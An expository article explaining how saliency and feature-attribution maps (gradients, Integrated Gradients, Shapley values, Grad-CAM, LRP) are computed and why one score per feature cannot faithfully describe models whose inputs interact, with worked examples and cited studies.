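# Saliency maps and the complexity of model reasoning: are they useful, and what would make them reliable?

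## What a saliency map is and how one is computed

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. These parts are called *features*. They are words in text, columns in a table, and usually pixels in an image, where the map appears as a heatmap over the picture. Saliency maps belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field of research on making models' behaviour understandable to people. (Researchers on human vision use the same term for something else, a map of where people look first.) Saliency maps are widely used, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them, especially when a model combines several features to reach its prediction.

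Saliency maps exist because nobody can tell which rule a neural network follows by inspecting the many numerical weights its output depends on. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. A saliency map is a very simple stand-in that gives each feature one number.

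### What goes in and what comes out

Every method starts from a trained model *f* and one input *x*, made up of features *x*₁ to *x*_d. For a classifier, *f*(*x*) is the score of a single class, say "gazelle". The method returns one number φᵢ for each feature. These numbers form the map when arranged in the shape of the original image. Features that raise the score are often shown in red and features that lower it in blue.

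Many methods also need a *baseline* *x′*, a reference input that represents the absence of information. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A pixel cannot be absent from an image, so another value must take its place. For object recognition, they recommend a black image as the baseline. Other methods average over a sample of training data. The user chooses the baseline, and the scores depend on that choice.

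### Methods built on the gradient

The **gradient** is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient-based saliency map shows only how sensitive the model's score is to a tiny change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes these sensitivities for all pixels. Some versions take the absolute values, which discards whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

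**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over *n* copies of the input, each with a little random noise ε added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image, after seeing that it varied sharply between images no human could tell apart. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies changed the map little.

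**Input times gradient** multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature. Multiplying it by the feature's value estimates how much of the current score comes from that feature, assuming the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. But if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets a saliency of 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model recognises the ball correctly.

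All of these methods can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so the model's only feature gets a score of 0.

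**Integrated Gradients** is their remedy. It moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The score is now the amount of the change in output between baseline and input that is attributed to the feature. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations. A feature that equals its baseline still scores 0, so the black ball still doesn't show up on the map when the baseline is black.

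### Shapley values

**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how far the output moves at each switch. The size of a feature's step can depend on which others went before it, so the method averages over all possible orders:

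$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is a set of features switched on before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula gives the average change in the model's output when feature *i* is switched on, taken over all orders.

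**SHAP** is Lundberg and Lee's version of the Shapley value for machine learning, usually with training data as the baseline. Their definition fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most software ignores this dependence and draws the missing values independently. Exact computation for *d* features needs 2^d evaluations of *v*, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For images, software either estimates the result by sampling or switches whole blocks of pixels together.

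### Methods that work inside the network

**Grad-CAM** scores regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when the method appeared, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack of grids *A*ᵏ, weights each by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive part:

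$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*Z* is the number of cells in a grid. Software then stretches *L* to the size of the image. The map is blurry, so it shows only roughly which areas contain patterns that push the model towards this class.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) begins with the output score, calls it "relevance", and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit *j* divides its relevance among the units *i* that fed it, in proportion to what each sent:

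$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to *j*. The relevance that arrives at the input is the map, which shows how much of the score traces back to each pixel. **DeepLIFT** distributes *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) instead of *f*(*x*) in the same way. It runs the baseline *x′* through the network too, and replaces each *x*ᵢ in the formula with the difference between the unit's two activities.

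LRP and DeepLIFT are more closely related to gradient methods than they appear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that a common form of LRP equals input times gradient when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. DeepLIFT resembles Integrated Gradients. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) explains that Integrated Gradients samples gradients along the path, while DeepLIFT approximates them from differences in activity. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' maps were highly correlated in practice, except in networks that multiply internal signals together.

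### Completeness and linearity

There are many formulas for computing saliency maps, so researchers have tried to choose among them by stating properties a good method should have. Two of these properties matter most for what follows.

A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

When the baseline is a sample of data, the average output over the sample replaces *f*(*x′*). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the output.

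Bilodeau and colleagues call a method *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the scores for a weighted sum of two networks must equal the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions models that pool the votes of several networks as a case where this broader property is desirable.

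| Method | Baseline | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | none | no | yes |
| Input times gradient | zero, implicitly | only in special cases, such as linear models | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | chosen by user | yes | yes |
| SHAP | usually training data | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | none | no | no guarantee |
| LRP | zero, implicitly | if the network has no bias terms and its activations map 0 to 0 | depends on rule and wiring |
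| DeepLIFT | chosen by user | unless the network multiplies internal signals | depends on wiring |

A few entries need explanation. Integrated Gradients is complete only for models that are smooth enough along the path, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that this condition, as originally stated, was too permissive. Bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, can absorb some of LRP's relevance before it reaches the input. "Wiring" matters because DeepLIFT, like LRP under some of its rules, can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a counterexample.

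Together, the two properties determine the scores for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Linearity lets each function be scored on its own, and completeness then requires that feature's score to be *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*x′*ᵢ). Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must therefore agree on such a model, and they can differ only when features interact.

### A linear example

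If *f* = 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 and a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the output is 4 and the baseline output is 0.

The gradient is (3, 1), the two coefficients. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path, which are 3 and 1 everywhere, and multiplies them by the distance each feature travels, which is 1, so it also gives (3, 1). Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. Switching on *a* first moves the output from 0 to 3, and *b* then takes it to 4. If *b* goes first, the output rises by 1 and then by 3. In both orders *a* adds 3 and *b* adds 1, so the average is again (3, 1). LRP splits the output of 4 in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives the same result.

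This map is complete for a reader who already knows that the model is linear, which the map does not show. From (3, 1), that reader can work out that removing *a* would drop the output to 1 and that doubling *a* would raise it to 7.

The gradient's agreement with the other methods also depends on setting both inputs to 1. Ancona and colleagues use the model *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, which predicts capital in ten years from two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the gradient ranks the second investment far ahead, at 10 against 1.05, but the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 reverse the order. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much another dollar in each investment would add, while the contributions measure how much of the predicted capital comes from each. The choice of baseline can also change the scores. For a linear model with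 independent features, SHAP multiplies a feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and the training average, so even a feature with a large coefficient scores 0 when its value equals that average.

### What people want maps for

One reason to use saliency maps is to detect *spurious features*, which correlate with the label in the training data but are not a valid basis for predicting it. For example, a network that predicts disease from X-rays may rely on a watermark, and a map that highlighted the watermark would reveal this.

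Others want to check a single prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest showing a doctor which part of a scan led to the model's recommendation, so that the doctor can compensate for the model's weaknesses. A rejected loan applicant might want to know which entry on the application to change.

Maps can also help people choose between models. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a user study in which untrained people used maps combining Grad-CAM with a finer gradient picture to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made identical predictions.

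The last use is to learn about the data from the model. Sundararajan and colleagues propose extracting rules from a network to use in a hand-built system. Bilodeau and colleagues describe how researchers analyzing cancer trials took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Such an interpretation may affect who is admitted to a trial.

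All of this requires *faithfulness*: the map has to match what the model in fact does.

### Why a plausible map is not evidence

A classifier may label a photograph "baseball bat" because it has learned to recognise bats by the presence of a hitter and a glove, an example from *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022). A map that highlights the bat would then be false, even though it matches what a person expects, because an accurate map would highlight the hitter and the glove. Researchers have often graded saliency methods by *localisation*, the overlap between the map and the region a human expects to matter. Kim and colleagues object that this confuses a correct explanation with a correct model. High accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on the expected region, since a wrong rule can score well on data that contain the same spurious features.

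Ancona and colleagues argue that judging maps by eye also favors methods whose maps match people's expectations, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network more closely. This is hard to avoid when there is no known right answer to compare a map against. Smilkov and colleagues therefore evaluated SmoothGrad by inspecting 200 images and judging whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might accurately show what the network uses, in which case smoothing them away removes information.

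How a map is displayed adds to the problem. Smilkov and colleagues cap the most extreme values because otherwise a map can come out almost entirely black. They also warn that multiplying a map by the input can copy sharp edges from the photograph into a map that had none. Some methods produce much the same map even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to formal properties because they could not think of an empirical test to distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model. But completeness is a weak safeguard on its own. For *f* = 3*a* + *b*, the scores (0, 4) have the same total as (3, 1), so both satisfy completeness, and only someone who already knows the formula can see that the first set is wrong.

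## What makes a model's reasoning complex, and how complex it is in practice

The scores (3, 1) were enough to describe 3*a* + *b* because neither input changes the effect of the other. Saliency maps may fail for the many rules in which inputs do change each other's effects. It is hard to know in advance which models follow such rules. People call a network complex when it is large and a task complex when it is difficult, but we can't infer from size or difficulty how complicated a rule the network has learned.

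### Four things called complexity

**Reasoning complexity** depends on how many parts of the input a model's rule uses and whether they act jointly. Kim and colleagues call a model's reasoning *simple* if it relies on a single region of the image and *complex* if it relies on interactions among several. In their baseball example, looking for the bat is simple reasoning, and requiring both the hitter and the glove is complex. They also describe a mixed case, in which the model relies on the glove if there is a hitter and on the bat if there isn't.

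A model's reasoning can be complex without being wrong. In medical imaging or autonomous driving, a model may have to consider several regions together to be accurate. Simple reasoning can also be flawed, since a model that relied on the hitter alone would be using a spurious feature.

The **order of interaction** describes the same thing mathematically. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The interaction between two features is the part of the output that appears only when both are present:

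$$I(a,b) = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For 3*a* + *b* this is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0. For a rule that needs both features it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two is present, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Larger groups of features can interact too. The order of a rule is the number of features in the longest product when the rule is written as a sum of products. In the table, *b*, *h* and *g* stand for the presence of the bat, the hitter and the glove.

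| Rule for "baseball bat" | Formula | Regions used | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bat | *b* | 1 | 1 |
| Half a point each for hitter and glove | ½*h* + ½*g* | 2 | 1 |
| Hitter and glove together | *hg* | 2 | 2 |
| Hitter or glove, but not both | *h* + *g* − 2*hg* | 2 | 2 |
| Glove if there is a hitter, otherwise bat | *b* + *hg* − *hb* | 3 | 2 |

The half-point rule uses two regions, but they don't interact. Kim and colleagues don't make clear whether this counts as complex reasoning, since they define the term by interactions in one place and by the number of regions in another. The difference matters for saliency maps because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can handle any sum of separate effects, so using several regions is a problem only when their effects depend on one another.

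The order also depends on what counts as a feature. Recognising a bat by its outline involves interactions among many pixels, all in one region. Kim and colleagues would call this simple reasoning, but for a method that scores single pixels, the rule has a very high order.

Whether parts of an input interact also depends on which output is measured. Suppose two patches of an image each add 2 to a classifier's score, which starts at 0. The patches don't interact in the score. But networks usually convert scores into probabilities, and for two classes the standard conversion turns scores of 0, 2 and 4 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Whichever patch appears first adds 0.38 to the probability and the other adds only 0.10, which is an interaction of −0.28.

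**Model size** means the network's depth (its number of layers), its width (the number of units in each layer) and its number of parameters. **Task difficulty** is a property of the problem: how many classes there are, how alike they look, or how often people get them wrong. (Theorists have further measures, such as the length of a rule's shortest description and the amount of computation needed to explain it.)

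A large network can follow a simple rule. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a watermark, a white square in the corner, to some of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave all the watermarked images the same label. The square covered 16 of each image's 1,024 pixels. After training, a network with 23.5 million parameters assigned that label to 99.68 per cent of images with the square, and a network with 2.3 million parameters did so for 99.64 per cent. On those images, both networks followed the same rule based on one region, although one network was about ten times larger.

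A tiny network, meanwhile, can compute exclusive-or with two ReLU units:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The network has only nine parameters, counting those that equal zero, yet the effect of each input depends on the other. Switching on *b* raises the output if *a* is off and lowers it if *a* is on.

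The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to how complex a model's reasoning is. Diagnosing disease from X-rays is hard, but a model that does it by relying on a watermark is using simple reasoning. The hitter-and-glove rule is complex, even though recognising a baseball bat is an easy task.

### Do larger networks have worse maps?

If larger networks learn more complex rules, and complex rules make saliency maps less accurate, then maps should get worse as networks grow. But deeper networks might instead learn more meaningful features, which would make the maps better. Researchers have looked for both effects and found mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

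*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared nine convolutional networks and two Vision Transformers, with between 7 and 303 million parameters. Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. The three tasks were detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and classifying photographs of pets. Each dataset included masks marking the infected area, the collapsed part of the lung or the animal. Cedro and Chlebus computed saliency maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and used two measures of how well the maps matched the masks. The first is the share of top-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. The second measures whether positive scores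 lie inside the mask and negative scores outside it.

Of 90 statistical tests of whether size mattered within a family of networks, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network did best in 11, and smaller ones matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most of the differences were negligible or small. Pretraining a network on a large collection of other images brought no consistent improvement either.

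These tests measure localisation, so a faithful map can still score low. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have detected collapsed lungs from something outside the marked area, since they classified reasonably well but their maps hardly overlapped with the masks. They add that these masks are very small and so easy to miss.

Network size also had little room to make a difference, because many maps did barely better than chance. If pixels were ranked at random, the share of top pixels inside the mask would be about the share of the image that the mask covers, which is 30 per cent for the pets and 1.4 per cent for the collapsed lungs. The actual shares ranged from 29 to 46 per cent for the pets and from 1 to 3 per cent for the collapsed lungs. The study thus gives no reason to expect better maps from a larger network, but it does not establish whether larger networks reason in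 more complex ways.

In an older benchmark, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) compared maps with the model's behaviour instead of with human annotations. They divided each image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. They then scored how closely the map's ranking of the patches matched the ranking by these drops, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The hole left by a deleted patch may affect the class score as well as the missing content, so they first trained each network further on images with a random patch missing.

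Agreement fell as networks of the ResNet family grew from 18 to 152 layers, and a wider version of the 50-layer ResNet scored lower than the standard one for most methods. The lower scores may mean that larger networks have worse maps, or that their rules contain more interactions between patches, which single deletions do not fully capture. For example, if either of two patches is enough for a network to recognise a dog, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test combinations of patches.

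He and colleagues had kept the rule fixed while varying the size. As a network learns to react to the white square, its probability for the chosen label rises, and a faithful map should increasingly highlight the square. They measured how closely the probability and the highlighting rose together. In a second test, they gradually revealed the square to a network that had already learned to react to it. In a third test, without the square, they compared changes in the map during training with changes in the network's error.

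Integrated Gradients did well on these tests for all four networks that He and colleagues compared, which ranged from 2.3 to 23.5 million parameters. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, became less faithful as the images went from handwritten digits to small photographs to larger photographs in 200 classes. So did a version of SHAP that also relies on random sampling. They concluded that the complexity of the data mattered more than that of the model. But the rule in two of their three tests was about as simple as possible. Their result suggests that a network's size alone does little harm to faithfulness when the rule is that simple, but it does not extend to rules that combine regions.

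Kim and colleagues varied both the rule and the network. Saliency maps became less accurate as the rule became more complex in all three network designs they tried, which ranged from a shallow network to the 16-layer VGG16.

Depth did matter in a study of text models, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022). The study tested each map by removing or masking the word with the largest score, positive or negative. If the score was positive, the model's confidence should have fallen, so a rise meant the map had the wrong sign. On two collections of texts labelled by sentiment, wrong signs became more common with almost every method as the models gained layers. Interactions could explain this, since the surrounding words can change the direction of a word's effect, just as one input can reverse the effect of the other in exclusive-or.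 But the extra layers may have changed the rule the model learned as well as its size, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to estimate how complex a model's reasoning is. Testing whether the trained network combines distant parts of its input is more direct.

### How complex are the rules of image classifiers?

One way to gauge this complexity is to test how well a network can do without combining distant regions of an image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) modifies a 50-layer ResNet to examine small patches separately. The resulting model, *BagNet*, computes the evidence in each patch for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then averages the evidence over all patches. A patch's position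 makes no difference, and no patch affects what another contributes. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6 per cent of images when it used patches of 33 × 33 pixels. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was about 80 per cent, which matches AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. When only the first guess counts, Hesse and colleagues list an accuracy of 64 per cent for BagNet and 76 per cent for the ordinary ResNet.

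Some of BagNet's evidence was spurious. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. BagNet used the wrong feature, but in a simple way that a saliency map can show.

Most ImageNet photographs, then, do not require complex reasoning in the sense of combining distant regions. But ordinary networks might combine them anyway, so Brendel and Bethge tested several for interactions. They replaced a set of separated patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches do not interact, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

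$$f(x) - f\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[f(x) - f(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

Here δᵢ is the change to patch *i*. Brendel and Bethge computed the correlation between the two sides across images. By this measure, VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

But the correlation can miss some interactions. If deleting all the patches together always had half the effect of the separate deletions added up, the patches would contain overlapping information, but the correlation would still be perfect. The test is therefore better at showing that a network is not additive than at showing that it is.

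Brendel and Bethge also found that BagNet's maps could predict which patches other networks relied on. They masked the 100 small patches that a map scored highest and measured how much probability the network still gave to its leading class. For the 50-layer ResNet, 0.26 remained with a map from BagNet with 17-pixel patches, compared with 0.38 for DeepLIFT and 0.49 for Integrated Gradients, both computed from the ResNet itself. A map of a simpler network thus identified the patches important to the ResNet better than the ResNet's own maps did. This suggests that the two networks share many local features, and that standard methods failed to find them even where the rule was probably not very complex.

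BagNet also shows how accurate a map can be when regions do not interact. On the single-deletion benchmark of Hesse and colleagues, BagNet's built-in maps scored 0.80, while the best general-purpose method on the ordinary ResNet scored 0.25. The benchmark accounts for part of this gap, because single deletions describe an additive model much better than one with interactions. Still, BagNet's map comes directly from the evidence the model adds up, while the other methods have to reconstruct each patch's contribution afterwards.

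More recent networks make greater use of how regions fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair were made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network got a point only if it recognised both, so it could not succeed by counting pieces and ignoring their arrangement. With nine possible objects, random guessing would earn a point on about 1 per cent of pairs.

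BagNets scored between 1 and 6 per cent, and the ordinary 50-layer ResNet scored 17 per cent. The best of the 86 networks approached human performance. A network's design and its accuracy on ImageNet do not determine how sensitive it is to the arrangement of parts. Two Vision Transformers of the same design had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, about 75 and 76 per cent, but the one trained to match images with text scored 78 per cent on the anagrams, while the one trained only to classify photographs scored 24 per cent.

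Doshi and colleagues then tested whether a high score depends on distant regions. In DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained on unlabelled images, they let patches draw information only from close neighbours, one layer at a time. Performance on the anagrams fell sharply when they did this in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they let patches draw only on more distant patches. The network must therefore have been combining information across the image, which is complex reasoning by Kim and colleagues' definition.

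The anagrams show what a network can do when local cues are useless. On an ordinary photograph, the same network might recognise a wolf from a patch of fur. Doshi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks with several predictive cues often picked up spurious ones that were easy to separate with a linear rule. Researchers call this preference for simple rules *simplicity bias*. If it applies widely, a network that can use a watermark will often do so, and complex reasoning will be most common where no simple cue is good enough. However, a simple rule in this sense may still add up evidence from many parts of an image.

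### Interactions in language models

Interactions between words are hard to avoid in text. For example, "not" changes the effect of "good". A passage of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three, which is far too many combinations to test one by one.

*SPEX* (2025) presents a method for finding interactions in inputs of this length. It assumes that interactions are *sparse*, meaning only a few of the possible combinations have a substantial effect. The method hides many different selections of words, records how the model's output changes, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to work out which combinations were responsible. It outperformed other methods at recovering interactions and matching the model's behaviour on three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. *ProxySPEX* (2025) builds on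 the same assumption and aims to run the model fewer times.

If interactions are sparse, a language model's reasoning may often be complex and still have a short description. A list of the few combinations of words that matter could explain an answer, even where no single word has a fixed effect. But sparse interactions can still be high-order. A rule with one interaction among ten words is as sparse as a rule with one interaction between two, but much harder to summarise with a score for each word.

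The evidence for sparsity is still narrow. *SPEX* acknowledges that its method can fail when interactions are not sparse, so good results on three datasets support the assumption for those tasks, not for language models in general. A review, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), also points to the small number of datasets and to a weakness in the HotpotQA test, which compared the method's results with supporting facts that people had marked as a flat set of words. A match can confirm that the method found relevant words, but not that the model combined them as the method reported.

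## Why one score per feature cannot describe conditional rules

Since "not" changes the effect of "good", no single number can describe what "good" contributes to a review. A saliency map still gives it only one. Rules small enough to work out by hand show what information this loses.

As before, features are either present (1) or absent (0). Unless otherwise noted, every feature is present in the input and absent in the baseline.

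### AND, OR, the average and exclusive-or

The rule "*a* and *b*" has the formula *ab*. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. In either order, the first feature leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature scores ½. Integrated Gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together and averages the slope with respect to each. When both features equal α, the slope with respect to *a* is *b*, which is also α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so *a* again scores ½, and so does *b* by symmetry.

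For "*a* or *b*", the formula is *a* + *b* − *ab*. Whichever feature is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values are again ½ and ½. The slope for Integrated Gradients is 1 − α, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages ½.

The third rule is the plain average, ½*a* + ½*b*. Each feature adds ½ in either order and the slope is ½ everywhere.

These three rules share one map, but they would have different consequences for someone acting on it. Suppose *a* and *b* are two entries on a loan application and the output is the chance of approval. Under the AND rule, an applicant who loses either entry loses the loan. Under the OR rule, losing just one entry doesn't affect the chance of approval. Under the average, losing one entry halves it.

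The problem is worse for exclusive-or, *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The first feature to appear raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second brings it back to 0, so each feature adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other. The slope on the path is 1 − 2α, which runs from 1 to −1. Both sets of values average to zero, so both methods give (0, 0), the same map they would give for a model that ignores its input. Yet removing either feature would change the output from 0 to 1. The scores still satisfy completeness, because they add up to zero and the output equals the baseline output.

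| Rule | Output | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Fall in output if *a* alone goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The gradient is different for each of the four rules. In these formulas, the output changes linearly with one feature when the other is held fixed, so the slope equals the effect of removing that feature. But the gradient for OR is (0, 0), which suggests that neither feature matters, even though removing both would change the output from 1 to 0. The gradient also depends on how the network behaves between 0 and 1, where the logical rule is undefined. A network that computes AND also has a gradient of (0, 0) if its output levels off before both features reach 1.

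### Why two different methods give the same answer

Shapley values switch features on one at a time, while Integrated Gradients moves them all at once, so their agreement on these rules may look like a coincidence. It follows from a theorem of the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. Let every feature be present independently with probability α, and let *F* be the expected output. The Shapley value of a feature is then the average slope of *F* along the diagonal on which all the probabilities are equal:

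$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha,\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

When a rule is a sum of products and no feature appears twice in the same product, *F* is the rule's own formula. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from all zeros to all ones, so for these rules the two methods compute the same integral.

A product of *k* features has slope α^(k−1) in each feature, which averages 1/*k*, so each feature gets an equal share. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each feature gets ⅓. We can therefore find the map of any such rule by writing it as a sum of products and dividing each coefficient equally among the features in its product. In exclusive-or, *a* gets 1 from its own term and −1 as its half of the product's coefficient of −2, for a total of 0. The map doesn't show which shares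 came from a product and which came from a feature acting alone.

Dividing credit equally can hide large differences between features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a function *f*(*x*) that multiplies *d* independent features, each averaging 0 in the data. The expected product is 0 until the last feature is known, so every feature scores *f*(*x*)/*d*, whatever its value. If three features have values of 10, 0.1 and 1, their product is 1 and each scores ⅓. But increasing the second feature by one unit would add 10 to the output, while increasing the first by one unit would add only 0.1.

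Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree on other functions. As *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out, Shapley values with a single baseline depend only on the function's values at the corners, where each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. Integrated Gradients depends on the function's gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), at *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 1 with a baseline of 0. Along the path *x*₂ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because each number adds 0 if it is changed from the baseline first and 1 if it is changed second. (The paper mistakenly prints 2.5 and −1.5.) Both maps are defensible accounts of the output, but a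 reader could not tell from either one that the rule takes a minimum.

### A rule with a branch

Conditional rules are harder still for a map, because some features decide which others count. Consider "if *b*, use *a*; otherwise use *t*":

$$f = ab + (1-b)t$$

When all three features are present, *b* selects *a*, so the output is 1 and *t* plays no part. Here is what each feature adds in each of the six orders:

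| Order | *a* | *b* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *t* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a*, *t*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *b*, *a*, *t* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, *t*, *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *t*, *a*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *t*, *b*, *a* | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The slopes along the path are α for *a*, α − α = 0 for *b*, and 1 − α for *t*.

So *t* gets as much credit as *a*, although the model isn't using it, and *b*, which did the selecting, gets none. In Owen's formula, the slope for *t* is 1 − α, the probability that *b* is absent, which averages ½ over the path. *t* therefore gets credit for situations in which *b* is absent, even though *b* is present in this input.

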